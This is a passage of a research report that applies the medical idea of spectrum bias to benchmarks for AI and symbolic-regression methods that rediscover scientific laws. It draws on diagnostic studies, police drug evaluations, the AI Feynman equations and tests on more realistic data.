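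The size of the overstatement also varies within radiology. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured silicone breast implants. Accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without symptoms, and twice as high as in studies that mixed the two. (A 14-fold difference makes sense if accuracy was measured as an odds ratio, but not as a percentage.) The effect was smaller in a comparison they describe of ways to handle unclear segments in scans of the heart's arteries. The area under the curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.93 when the researchers counted every unclear result as an error, and between 0.96 and 0.99 with other approaches, such as leaving out the unclear segments.

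Bias seems to affect sensitivity more than specificity, and the coronavirus tests fit this pattern. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* reports consistent evidence that case-control designs affect measured accuracy. It also reports that the various sources of bias generally had stronger effects on sensitivity.

### When selection lowers the measured accuracy

A restricted sample can also make a test look worse. In the 2006 survey, studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had half the diagnostic odds ratio of studies that selected patients by their symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that doctors who strongly suspect a disease may treat it or move on to something more definitive without ordering the test, and that doctors who think the disease very unlikely may not order it either. The patients who are referred would then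 be the doubtful cases, so the study would have fewer easy positives and fewer easy negatives.

The lower figure is the relevant one if doctors will go on using the test only for patients they are unsure about, but it would understate the test's accuracy if a hospital planned to give the test to everyone with the symptoms.

Researchers can also lose the clear-cut cases when the reference standard is expensive or invasive, since they may not want to operate on a patient to confirm what is already obvious. In the invented clinic where severe cases made up 15% of the patients with the disease, overall sensitivity was 65%. Without the severe cases it would be 59%. Rutjes and colleagues estimated a relative ratio of 1.5 for studies that did not enroll patients consecutively, while Lijmer and colleagues had found no effect on average. Rutjes and colleagues think the surveys may disagree because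 some early studies probably left out complicated patients, which raises measured accuracy, while others left out the obvious ones, which lowers it.

Some researchers choose hard cases on purpose. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compares AI models with human experts on 50 difficult cases. Its creators acknowledge that this selection introduces spectrum bias, but say they wanted to test the systems' limits, not represent routine work. A low score on such a set would be a poor guide to how a system performs on routine scans.

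The expected bias doesn't always show up. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies, then removed the four that had recruited controls whom nobody suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and the paper concluded that overall performance had not materially changed. With so few studies, the interval for sensitivity runs from 59% to 92%, so a moderate bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

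### A large difference without a flawed study

*Helicobacter pylori* is a bacterium that lives in the stomach. A pathologist can look for it under the microscope in a stained piece of stomach lining, or a laboratory can look for its DNA with PCR, which is more sensitive. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) compared the two methods in 106 Portuguese shipyard workers and 102 outpatients at a hospital in Maputo, Mozambique, all with indigestion. The same experienced pathologists examined the samples from both groups, which were taken under the same protocol.

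With PCR as the reference standard, the pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of 104 infected people in Portugal, a sensitivity of 96.2% (90.4 to 98.9). In Mozambique they found it in 63 of 95, or 66.3% (55.9 to 75.7). A doctor in Maputo who relied on the Portuguese figure would expect to miss about 4 of every 100 infections but would miss 34.

Lunet and colleagues think that the Mozambican patients had fewer bacteria in their stomachs. Among people who were positive by both methods, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had only mild colonisation, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese. This evidence is indirect, because the pathologists could not grade the infections they missed, which are the ones in question. Earlier treatment, which 30% of the Mozambicans reported, might also have reduced the number of bacteria. But when the researchers excluded these patients, sensitivity in Mozambique was still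 66.1%.

The laboratories also extracted the DNA differently, from frozen tissue in Portugal and from paraffin-preserved tissue in Mozambique. Lunet and colleagues argue that this can't explain the gap. If PCR had missed some infections in the Mozambican samples, the pathologists would probably have missed them too, so their true sensitivity would be even lower.

The difference also affects estimates of how common the infection is. Microscopy found it in 95% of the Portuguese group and 64% of the Mozambican group, a gap of more than 30 points, while PCR found it in 98% and 93%. Most of the apparent difference between the groups therefore came from using microscopy.

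This spectrum effect is hard to predict from the setting. Sensitivity was lower among hospital patients, who in many diseases are the more obvious cases, and higher among workers who had volunteered for a survey at their shipyard.

### Medical AI outside its test sets

Programs that read medical images also had promising early results that were later corrected. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, researchers often estimated the accuracy of early systems on curated, retrospective collections of images that differed considerably from those of the patients on whom the systems would later be used.

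*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of programs that look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans, found that the average sensitivity of research algorithms was 6.6 percentage points lower in real clinical settings than on benchmarks. For commercial systems, it was 7.7 points lower. In both groups, sensitivity fell from roughly 95% to somewhat under 90%. The commercial systems did worst on epidural bleeding, which collects between the skull and the outer covering of the brain, where they lost 13.4 points. Specificity hardly changed for the research algorithms and fell by 3.3% for the commercial systems.

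These losses are about as large as those of the coronavirus tests, but the case mix probably accounts for only part of them. The researchers list several other possible causes, including different scanner settings and poorer images from busy emergency departments. A program can lose accuracy just from being used at another hospital. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports a pooled sensitivity of 94% (88 to 97) in studies that used internal test data and 85% (77 to 91) in studies that used external data, with nearly the same specificity. Both patients and scanners differ between hospitals, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

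A benchmark can have a smaller share of severe cases than a hospital, which is the opposite of the "sickest of the sick" pattern. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) compares three public collections of skin images with 5,811 cases from a hospital's consultation service. A language model graded the severity of each case, and physicians verified its grades. About 19% of the cases in each public collection were severe, compared with 44% of the hospital's cases. These proportions alone don't show which set is harder to diagnose, because a severe skin disease isn't necessarily easy to identify.

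Prevalence can also change without much effect on sensitivity. For *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, researchers in Brazil trained a program to spot an artery that takes an unusual course near the knee. They deliberately included extra positive cases in their own data, so that 37.7% of the scans showed the condition. In an external set of 617 scans meant to approximate real conditions, only 6.0% did. Sensitivity remained high, but precision (positive predictive value) fell, as it usually does when a condition becomes rarer. Sensitivity may have held up because an artery either takes the unusual course or doesn't, which leaves few borderline cases.

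In this literature, "real-world" doesn't always mean consecutive patients. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study in which 652 physicians and several AI systems diagnosed 1,117 standardised cases. The set was meant to reflect everyday practice and included rare and atypical lesions. ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026) reports that an older neural network got 56.7% right, less than any group of physicians, while the best of the newer models reached 72.2% and the most experienced dermatologists 74.2%. The set is a harder test than a collection of typical lesions, but its cases were still selected.

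*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers every lesion that an AI system called DERM assessed during its first three months in a hospital department in the north-west of England. DERM's sensitivity was 95.3% (90.5 to 98.1), compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists. Its positive predictive value was 46.5%, compared with 62.1% for the dermatologists. DERM caught nearly all the cancers even though nobody had selected the cases for it, but more than half of its positive results were false alarms.

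## What plays the part of the patient, the disease and the control in a rediscovery test?

A diagnostic study needs patients, a disease, people without the disease and a reference standard. Each has a counterpart in law-finding, though rediscovery tests usually leave out the counterpart of the people without the disease. Searches of the web and of preprints found nobody who has applied the term "spectrum bias" to rediscovery tests, so this mapping is the report's own.

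The patient corresponds to a data set together with its context: what the columns stand for, how the numbers were collected and what range they cover. Context matters because the same numbers can be easier to interpret in columns headed "mass" and "gravity" than in columns headed "x₁" and "x₂".

The disease corresponds to a law of the sought form governing the data. The form matters because every data set has causes of some kind. A shop's daily takings depend on the weather, its prices and its customers' habits, but probably not through any short formula, so a method that looks for short formulas should report nothing. Other methods look for conserved quantities, which keep the same value while a system moves, such as the energy of a pendulum without friction. A pendulum with friction loses energy, so a method that reports its energy as conserved is wrong.

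A positive result is a formula that the method reports with confidence. Most symbolic regression programs return a formula for any table of numbers, much as a glucose meter gives a reading for any drop of blood, so someone has to add a cut-off, such as a maximum error on held-out data. A more lenient cut-off accepts more true laws but also more false ones.

| Diagnostic study | Law-finding method |
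|---|---|
| Patient | Data set with its context |
| Disease | A law of the sought form governs the data |
| Person without the disease | Data set that no such law governs |
| Positive result | Formula that the method reports with confidence |
| Reference standard | The law that generated the data |
| Sensitivity | Recovery rate |
| Specificity | One minus the false-law rate |
| Severe disease | Clean data, few variables, a short formula |
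| Look-alike condition | Data that a short formula fits by accident, or only over a narrow range |

The reference standard is often better than in medicine, because the researchers generated the data from a known law. They still have to decide what counts as the same law. Kahlmeyer and colleagues accept a formula that differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor, so F = 2mg would count as rediscovering F = mg.

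One difference from a medical test is that a law-finding method can be right that a law governs the data and still report the wrong one, such as F = 9.8m for measurements that include the Moon. A positive pregnancy test in a pregnant woman is fully correct. The recovery rate counts a wrong law the same as no law, although only the wrong law misleads the user. The closest medical equivalent of a law-finding method is a test that has to name the disease as well as detect it.

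### The missing controls

Kahlmeyer and colleagues define their task on the assumption that a compact formula generated the data. Their benchmark has 10,000 public formulas and 1,000 secret ones, and every problem has a law behind it. It therefore doesn't penalize a program for always returning a confident formula.

Benchmarks built on real measurements can have the same gap. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 118 problems from current research in six disciplines for *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* They admitted a problem only if a published paper gave an established closed-form law for it, meaning a formula written in ordinary functions. This rule is sensible for comparing new formulas with published ones, but it excludes every data set for which the right answer is "no law".

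Ray's *From Data to Laws* (2026) describes a test that includes controls. Ray simulated nine physical systems, four of which he listed as having a conserved quantity and five as having none. His program trains a small neural network to output a number that stays nearly constant as the system moves, then searches for a formula. He reports that it found a law for each of the first four systems and correctly found none for the other five. Some rival programs returned false laws. One gave the square of a single momentum as a conserved quantity in a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another).

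The controls also exposed a weakness in an earlier stage of Ray's program. For the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection with chaotic motion, the program produced an expression that varied by only about 0.03% as the system moved, well inside the 1% limit for accepting a law. But the expression had practically the same value from every starting point, so it gave no information about the system. Ray's program has a filter that rejects such expressions. When he switched the filter off, the program reported a false law for the Lorenz system. Its scores on the four systems with laws did not change, so the two versions would have scored the same on a rediscovery test with only those four.

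At least two of Ray's controls are mislabelled. A double pendulum without friction conserves its total energy, and Ray derives his equations for it from an energy function. The restricted three-body problem, in which a small object moves under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon, also has a known conserved quantity in its standard form, the Jacobi integral. "No law" was the wrong answer for both systems, but the program received credit for it. If they count as cases with a law, the program found four laws out of six, and it correctly reported "no law" for at most three controls.

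*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes negative controls for AI agents that analyse data to answer research questions. The researchers gave the agents data in which the explanatory variable explained none, or only 1%, of the variation in the outcome, and some agents still answered yes. Asked whether having children makes extramarital affairs less likely, one agent gave 80 on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Most of these errors occurred because the agent misunderstood statistical significance, or tried several models and trusted the most significant one. A program that searches through thousands of formulas runs a similar risk.

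### What a reported law is worth

Suppose a scientist gives a method 100 data sets, 20 of which obey a law of the form the method is designed to find. The table compares two invented sets of accuracy figures.

| | Recovery rate 90%, false-law rate 10% | Recovery rate 40%, false-law rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True laws from the 20 governed data sets | 18 | 8 |
| False laws from the other 80 | 8 | 16 |
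| Share of reported laws that are true | 69% | 33% |

Both columns could describe the same method. The left-hand figures might come from a test on clean textbook laws and random noise, and the right-hand figures from the scientist's own data, which include hard cases and look-alikes. Going by the left-hand figures, the scientist would expect about two in three reported laws to be true, when only one in three would be.

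A rediscovery test without controls measures only the recovery rate, which isn't enough to show how many of a method's reported laws are true. If 20% of datasets contain a law, a method with a 90% recovery rate could also report a law for 1% of the datasets without one, in which case 96% of its reported laws are true. If it reports a law for all of those datasets, 18% are true.

*The Certainty Bound* (2026), on the reliability of scientific findings, gives a formula for the point at which true and false positives are equally common. In the terms used here, most reported laws are false if the share of data sets with a law is below

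false-law rate ÷ (recovery rate + false-law rate).

This threshold is 0.10 ÷ 1.00, or 10%, with the left-hand figures and 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or 33%, with the right-hand ones. The scientist's 20% is between the two.

The table also assumes, in the method's favor, that it reports no formula whenever it fails on a governed data set. If the method reported a wrong formula each time instead, there would be 2 more false laws on the left and 12 more on the right, and the shares of true laws would fall to 64% and 22%.

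A benchmark with controls would measure the false-law rate but, as in any two-gate study, not the share of reported laws that are true in practice. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a spinal abscess study that took 63 patients with the condition and two matched controls for each. Five patients and one control had the classic combination of fever, back pain and neurological symptoms, and the study reported a positive predictive value of 5 out of 6, or 83%. That figure holds only if a third of people with back pain in an emergency department have an abscess. If one in 1,000 did, the same data would imply a predictive value of about 1%.

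Researchers can estimate predictive value directly by following up the positive results. *When AI Does Science* (2025) did this for three radiation biology claims made by KOSMOS, an AI system that analyses scientific data autonomously. The evaluators judged one claim well supported, one plausible but unproven and one false. That gives a predictive value between one third and two thirds, based on only three claims. The evaluators used the same data as KOSMOS, so they could confirm associations but not causes.

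### A precedent from police work

The concept of spectrum bias is already used outside medicine. Some American police officers are specially trained to examine drivers and judge whether they are impaired by a drug, and by which kind. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) uses a checklist designed for medical diagnostic tests to examine the three studies that prosecutors usually cite as evidence that these judgements are accurate.

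In one of them, a field study that Compton published in 1986, a drug turned up in the blood 94% of the time when the officers said one was present. But the researchers included only arrested drivers who seemed drugged on a quick examination. Of these 173 drivers, 162 had drugs in their blood. The officers said that every driver had taken something, so they were bound to be right 94% of the time. Kane points out that a coin toss would have scored the same, since 94% of the drivers whose toss came up heads would also have had drugs in their blood.

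He calls this "forensic spectrum bias", because the sample consisted of people the police already thought they could prove guilty. Prevalence explains the coin-toss result, but the studies also covered a narrow range of cases. The highlighted results of one laboratory study were for people who had taken three or six times the usual dose. For every drug tested at more than one dose, officers were worse at recognising the lower dose.

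Compton's 94% also includes cases where an officer named the wrong kind of drug but the laboratory found another. A law-finding method would benefit in the same way if researchers credited it for reporting any formula whenever a law existed. Rediscovery tests are stricter, because they check which formula the method returned. But Compton's study had almost no negative cases, and rediscovery tests have none, since every problem has a law.

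### Case mix, recall and tuning

Even if textbook laws were not easy to find, a method could do too well on them because it already contained the answer or because its designers had adjusted it until the answer came out. Both cases correspond to the second problem that Ransohoff and Feinstein described, in which the person reading the test knows the diagnosis.

The law of weight, F = mg, can illustrate case mix, recall and tuning. Four clean rows with only the relevant columns are an easy case, so they illustrate case mix. A language model given columns for mass and gravity may recall F = mg without using the numbers. A researcher is tuning a program if it first returns F = 9.8m and the researcher changes its settings until it returns F = mg.

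The police studies contain versions of the last two. In the laboratory study, the officers knew which categories of drug the researchers might have given. In another study, up to 80% of the officers' drug predictions may have come in cases where the driver had confessed or a search had found drugs. Kane objects that such predictions can be correct without showing that the physical examination works.

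A narrow case mix and recall of memorised laws distort the score in different ways, so they need different remedies. With a narrow case mix, the recovery rate is still correct for the kind of problem in the test. If researchers report results by kind of problem, users can reweight them, as with severity strata in medicine. Recall makes the score wrong even for the problems in the test, so reweighting can't correct it. Researchers have to use laws that the model cannot have memorised, or find out which ones it has.

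Huang and colleagues tried the second approach. They gave 14 language models a description of each problem's variables but no data, and asked for the formula five times. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three attempts matched the published one. All 14 models recalled 11 of the 118 formulas, none recalled 46, and some but not all recalled the other 61. Success on one of the 11 that every model recalled is weak evidence that a model can infer a law from data. Success on one of the 46 is stronger evidence, though the data might still prompt a model to recall a formula that the description alone did not.

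Tuning is harder to detect from outside because it can happen in the design of a method. Ray used polynomial building blocks for systems whose conserved quantities he knew to be polynomials, and logarithms for a model of predators and prey whose conserved quantity contains logarithms. He set the 1% limit after observing where true and spurious laws usually fall. He also ran the program without the special logarithm step, and it still found a law for the predators and prey. But a scientist with unexplained data would not know which building blocks to supply or whether the 1% limit was suitable.

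The usual remedy is to fix the method first and then test it on problems its designers haven't seen. Kahlmeyer and colleagues keep the formulas in their test set secret. For each request, their website shuffles the problems, the rows and the order of the variables. It returns only average scores and accepts each set of answers once. This makes tuning to particular answers difficult and recall less likely. It doesn't address case mix, because the secret problems could still be easy, and the test set still has no controls.

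Conversely, a hard problem can be useless as a test if the method can recall the answer. Planck's law of radiation is fairly complicated, but a language model that has read physics textbooks may have memorized it. A short formula that nobody has published would be simple in form but impossible to recall.

### Can anyone sample unknown laws?

Nobody can list undiscovered laws the way a hospital can list the patients who arrive with chest pain. Without a population to sample, it seems meaningless to say that a test has the wrong case mix.

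*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that do research. Checking only whether a system's outcomes are correct is defensible if the system will work on the same kind of data as in the check, like a classifier trained and tested on one kind of data. But discovery often depends on small, unexpected effects at the edge of what scientists have studied, where the data differ from those in the check.

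This is a good reason to doubt any precise correction. The 20 governed data sets out of 100 in the example above are invented, and nobody knows the real proportion for any branch of science. But the objection doesn't make a high recovery rate more trustworthy, because it applies equally to the claim that success on known laws will carry over to unknown ones.

The population could also consist of data sets instead of laws. A laboratory could record every data set to which its staff apply a law-finding method, as a hospital enrols consecutive patients, and establish later which reported laws were true. The Busselton study of CEA needed four years of follow-up, and it might take much longer to settle whether a proposed law is true.

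*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* suggests a quicker, partial test in which a system is run on conditions where a familiar relationship is known to fail, to see whether it detects the failure. A spring, for instance, stretches in proportion to the force on it until the force becomes too great. A method that still reports this proportion for an overstretched spring has mistaken a look-alike for a case. The test works only where scientists already understand the failure, so it covers the limits of known relationships but not relationships that are still unknown.

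### Difficulty without a severity scale

Tuberculosis tests miss people with few bacteria, and the number of bacteria explains much of the variation in the tests' sensitivity. Laws have no obvious equivalent to this number. Kahlmeyer and colleagues vary six features of their problems: the number of variables, the number of operations in the formula, the number of data points, the range of values, the amount of noise and how the points are spread over the range. A problem can be easy in some of these respects and hard in others.

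Difficulty also depends on the method. Some symbolic regression programs are trained on a large collection of formulas and can fail on something as simple as x² if the values come from outside the range used in training. A program that tries every short formula in turn would find x² inside or outside that range.

Medicine has some of this complexity too. Kidney failure, for instance, is a look-alike when the test is BNP for heart failure, but not when it is a throat swab. A weighted average only requires that researchers can sort cases into groups and measure accuracy in each. The groups don't need to form a scale from mild to severe.

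Dividing the problems by every feature would leave too few in each group. Six features with three levels each give 729 combinations, so a benchmark of 1,000 problems would average fewer than two per combination. Researchers would have to choose the one or two features that matter most for their intended use, and they could choose wrongly. The analogy therefore supports reporting results separately for different kinds of problem, but it doesn't provide a single corrected score.

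### Checking a formula on new data

Unlike a positive blood test, which gives one answer about one patient, a formula makes a prediction for every new measurement. Scientists can therefore try to refute it, and many false laws should fail quickly. In the example of 100 data sets, suppose a check on new data rejects three quarters of the false laws and none of the true ones. The share of reported laws that are true then rises from 69% to 90% in the left-hand column and from 33% to 67% in the right-hand column.

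This is probably the most important difference between law-finding and diagnosis, and in some fields the check is nearly conclusive. *Discovering New Interpretable Conservation Laws as Sparse Invariants* (Liu, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that looks for conserved quantities in systems whose equations are already known. It found 14 in a fluid mechanics problem where experts had known of 12, and 3 in an atmospheric chemistry problem where they had known of 2. Anyone can check such a result by differentiating the formula and substituting the equations. Success at rediscovery carried over to discovery here, but the new laws were closely related to the old ones and came from the same systems, and the researchers say that those in one of the two examples were somewhat expected in hindsight.

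The check is weaker when scientists have only measurements. New data may not distinguish rival formulas, such as x² and x² + log x at large values of x. New measurements may also cover the same narrow range as the old ones. For example, F = 9.8m would pass any number of rough checks on Earth.

Huang and colleagues measured how well fit to held-back data identifies a valid law. They scored each formula on its fit and, separately, on whether it met scientific requirements taken from the published literature. Among 9,279 pairs of formulas for the same problem that differed in fit, the better-fitting formula was also the more valid one in 53.6%; chance would give 50%. They counted a tie on validity as half an agreement, which pulls the figure towards 50%. Agreement rose to 66.4% when the difference in fit was large. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance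 peak that doesn't exist.

New data also cannot help with a law that the method failed to report, because, as *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out, a missed discovery leaves nothing to check. In the right-hand column of the example, the method misses 12 of the 20 laws, and the scientist could not tell those 12 data sets from the ones with no law to find.

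## Are textbook laws, as benchmarks present them, the easy cases?

Textbook laws, as benchmarks present them, are mostly the easy cases, and convenient data seem to make them easy at least as much as the simplicity of the laws does. When researchers kept the textbook equations but made the measurements more like those of a real experiment, most programs recovered far fewer of the equations. The programs in this section don't use language models, so recall of known laws cannot explain their scores.

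### The AI Feynman test

Much of the later work in this field uses the 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) took from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a university course, for their paper *AI Feynman*. They preferred the most complex equations and left out any with derivatives or integrals. For each equation, they generated 100,000 rows of data, drawing the value of every variable at random between 1 and 5. They adjusted this range only where it would have led to something impossible, such as the square root of a negative number. The data had no noise and no columns that the equation didn't need, and their equation-finding program also received the units of every variable.

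The AI Feynman program works by making a problem smaller. It uses the units to combine variables, then tries polynomials, then tries every short formula in order of length. If these steps fail, it trains a neural network to imitate the data and uses the network to look for regularities. For example, if adding the same amount to two variables never changes the output, only their difference matters, so one variable can replace both. Newton's law of gravity has nine variables when it includes the coordinates of both objects. The program used the units to reduce these to six, used the network to find two such differences and a way to split the problem in two, and solved both parts with polynomials.

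AI Feynman found all 100 equations. Eureqa, a commercial program that Udrescu and Tegmark considered the best available alternative, found 71 with the same two-hour limit per equation. (Their conclusion gives 68%, but their table of individual equations shows 71.) Analysis of units alone was enough to solve about a quarter of the equations, but AI Feynman still found 93 with that step switched off.

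Udrescu and Tegmark call the 100 equations a training set, because they had improved the program until it did well on them. Once the program was final, they chose 20 more equations from other textbooks for being famous and complicated. AI Feynman solved 18 of these (90%) and Eureqa solved 3 (15%). One of AI Feynman's two failures was the formula for the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. It contains a fifth power, so its output varies enormously, and the neural network was not accurate enough to show that the formula could be split. Trying formulas in order of length instead would have taken about two years.

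Udrescu and Tegmark also tried a published collection of formulas that mostly don't come from science. AI Feynman found 66.7% of these and Eureqa 48.9%. They explain the lower score by pointing out that arbitrary formulas lack the symmetries the program exploits. Laws of physics may therefore be easier to find than formulas in general, but an undiscovered law of physics might well have the same symmetries and be easier to find for the same reason.

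These results date from 2020. In 2021 William La Cava and colleagues made the Feynman equations a core part of SRBench, a benchmark that compares many symbolic regression programs. A later version of AI Feynman recovered 53.0% of them there, the highest rate of any program but far below what Udrescu and Tegmark had reported. The laws were the same, so much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams ran the program.

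Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that publishing SRBench's data made fair comparisons of new programs impossible, and that competitions in 2022 and 2023 addressed this by adding unknown formulas. SRBench's 2025 version ranks programs mainly by how well they predict, which is a different goal from recovering the law.

### A speed of light between 1 and 5

*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) lists several problems with the AI Feynman data. The original tables treat physical constants as variables. The speed of light takes random values between 1 and 5, and so does the permittivity of empty space, whose real value is about 8.9 × 10⁻¹² in standard units. No experiment could produce such a table. A column for a constant also gives away part of the answer. Max Planck could not have had a column for Planck's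 constant when he worked out his law of radiation in 1900, because the constant came out of the law.

Some problems also become identical when their variables are renamed x₁ and x₂. The friction law F = μN and the law for the force on an electric charge, F = qE, both become y = x₁x₂, with both variables between 1 and 5. About a quarter of the original problems have one to five such duplicates. A program that solves one will solve the others, so the recovery rate counts the same success more than once.

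The original tables also leave out irrelevant variables. In an example from Matsubara and colleagues, someone who doesn't yet know the friction law also measures the object's contact area and speed. Neither belongs in the formula, and finding this out is part of discovering the law.

Finally, data from a narrow range can hide part of a law. Matsubara and colleagues mention the Lorentz transformation, which relates positions measured by two observers in relative motion. The older Galilean transformation is x′ = x − ut, where u is the relative speed and t is the time. The Lorentz version divides this by √(1 − u²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At an airliner's speed, this changes the result by less than one part in a trillion, so any program would find the Galilean formula from airliner data. At half the speed of light, it changes the result by 15%.

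The same thing happens with Planck's law, which contains the expression eˣ − 1, where x is proportional to frequency divided by temperature. When x is above 5, leaving out the −1 changes the result by less than 1%. Data from that range alone would support a simpler but incorrect law.

However, values between 1 and 5 don't always hide the relativistic part of a law, and may even exaggerate it. If an object's speed is 2 and the speed of light is 4, the object is moving at half the speed of light. More realistic data can make the effect harder to see. Matsubara and colleagues' version of the formula for how motion changes the frequency of light uses speeds between 10⁵ and 10⁷ metres per second. Over that range, the relativistic square root in the formula differs from 1 by at most 0.06%, a difference that noise of 0.1% would probably hide.

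### Recovery rates on realistic data

Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt the data for 120 equations. They fixed the constants at their real values and chose ranges to suit a typical experiment for each law, usually covering a factor of 100. A spring constant, for example, runs from 100 to 10,000 newtons per metre. They then made a second version by adding one to three irrelevant columns of random numbers to each table.

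The table shows the share of equations that each of eight programs recovered. The rates for the original data come from SRBench, and Matsubara and colleagues quote them for five of the programs. The last column and the realistic-range rates for uDSR, PySR and E2E are calculated from the results Matsubara and colleagues report for easy, medium and hard problems.

| Program | Original data | Realistic ranges | Realistic ranges and irrelevant variables |
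|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 53.0% | 9.2% | 0% |
| AFP-FE | 26.1% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| AFP | 20.4% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| DSR | 19.1% | 15.8% | 3.3% |
| gplearn | 15.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| PySR | – | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| uDSR | – | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| E2E | – | 0% | 0% |

AFP, AFP-FE, gplearn and PySR improve a population of formulas by a process modelled on evolution. DSR uses a neural network that proposes formulas and learns from how well they fit the data, and uDSR combines this approach with other techniques. E2E is a neural network trained beforehand on a large collection of formulas.

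DSR is the exception. Its rate fell by only 3.3 percentage points with realistic ranges, which was not statistically significant, though with 120 equations the data are still compatible with a real fall of up to about 13 points. AI Feynman fell from first to second, behind DSR, among the five programs with both figures. Someone who chose a program by its score on the original data would have picked AI Feynman, a poor choice for data with realistic ranges.

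AI Feynman's score may have fallen for several reasons. The wide ranges make outputs vary over many orders of magnitude, which is why the program failed on gravitational waves. Fixing the constants also changes the search. Planck's law then has a number of about 7.6 × 10⁻¹² inside the exponential, and the 2020 version of the program, unlike Eureqa, had no general way to fit numbers in the middle of a formula.

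Not every change made the problems harder. With the permittivity fixed, Coulomb's formula for an electric field has two variables instead of three, though the program must find a coefficient of about 9 billion. The energy of a raised weight, U = mgz, becomes 9.8 times the product of two variables, so it has almost the same form as the friction law. The new data may therefore still contain many near-duplicates with different ranges.

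As in medicine, the overall success rate depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Matsubara and colleagues classed 30 equations as easy, 40 as medium and 50 as hard, based on formula length and the width of the variables' ranges. With realistic ranges and no irrelevant variables, PySR recovered 60% of the easy equations, 30% of the medium and 4% of the hard. If 60% of the equations had been easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, its overall rate would have been 45%. With the easy and hard shares swapped, it would have been 17%.

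### Irrelevant variables

Irrelevant variables lowered the recovery rate of every program that had recovered anything. PySR went from recovering 32 equations to 8, DSR from 19 to 4 and AFP from 7 to 5. AFP recovered few equations to begin with, so its small decline isn't evidence that it handles irrelevant variables well.

Goodness of fit barely reflected this drop. Matsubara and colleagues counted the formulas that accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in test data. DSR found 51 of these when the data had no irrelevant variables and 52 when it did, while the number of laws it recovered fell by almost four fifths. About 45% of its well-fitting formulas in the second case contained an irrelevant variable.

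In the friction problem, x₂ was the irrelevant variable. DSR found the correct product x₀x₁ but multiplied it by exp(−x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)) and cos(x₀x₂). If x₂ is close to zero, both extra factors are close to 1 and the formula fits. AFP, AFP-FE and PySR returned the correct law.

If a good fit counts as a positive result, at most 4 of DSR's 52 positives (8%) were the right law, compared with at most 8 of PySR's 11 (73%). None of PySR's 11 well-fitting formulas contained an irrelevant variable. A scientist could therefore have trusted a well-fitting formula from PySR much more than one from DSR, even though DSR produced many more of them. These percentages come from data sets that all have a law, so they would be lower on a collection that included data sets without one.

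In a separate study, Matsubara and colleagues asked 23 volunteers who had or were working towards doctorates to rate how close various formulas were to the true equations. The ratings barely correlated with goodness of fit (0.005) but correlated moderately (−0.42) with the number of changes needed to turn the formula into the true equation. The correlation is negative because fewer changes mean a closer match.

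The irrelevant columns are somewhat artificial. Their typical size could be anything from about 10⁻³² to 10³², and they were unrelated to the other columns. A physicist would probably notice a column of numbers around 10⁻²⁵ and ask what it was. But real irrelevant measurements are often correlated with relevant ones. For example, a heavier block usually has a larger contact area. Such columns could be much harder to reject, like the look-alike conditions in a diagnostic study.

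### Noise

Udrescu and Tegmark added random errors to each equation's output and increased them tenfold at a time until AI Feynman could no longer recover the equation. It recovered almost half the equations with errors of 1% of the output's typical size, and most with errors of 0.01%. The more complicated laws were harder to recover from noisy data. F = qE needed 10 rows of data and could be recovered with 1% noise, while Newton's law of gravity needed a million rows and could be recovered with only 0.001%. Udrescu and Tegmark also adjusted the program's tolerance to the noise level so that it would return nothing instead of an approximate formula. They knew the noise level because they had added the noise themselves, whereas a scientist would have to estimate it.

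Matsubara and colleagues tested five programs on their 30 easy equations at the noise levels SRBench uses. They scored each formula by its edit distance from the true formula (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other), divided by the length of the true formula. A score of 0 means the two formulas match apart from their numerical coefficients, and the maximum is 1.

| Program | No noise | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
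|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSR | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AI Feynman | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| AFP | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AFP-FE | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| gplearn | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

All five programs' performance fell more between no noise and 0.1% noise than between 0.1% and 1%. One likely reason is that, without noise, only the true formula fits perfectly. With a little noise, no formula does, and a wrong one with an extra term can fit slightly better than the right one. DSR, which had held up on the realistic ranges, lost the most from the first 0.1% of noise and ended up no better than AFP.

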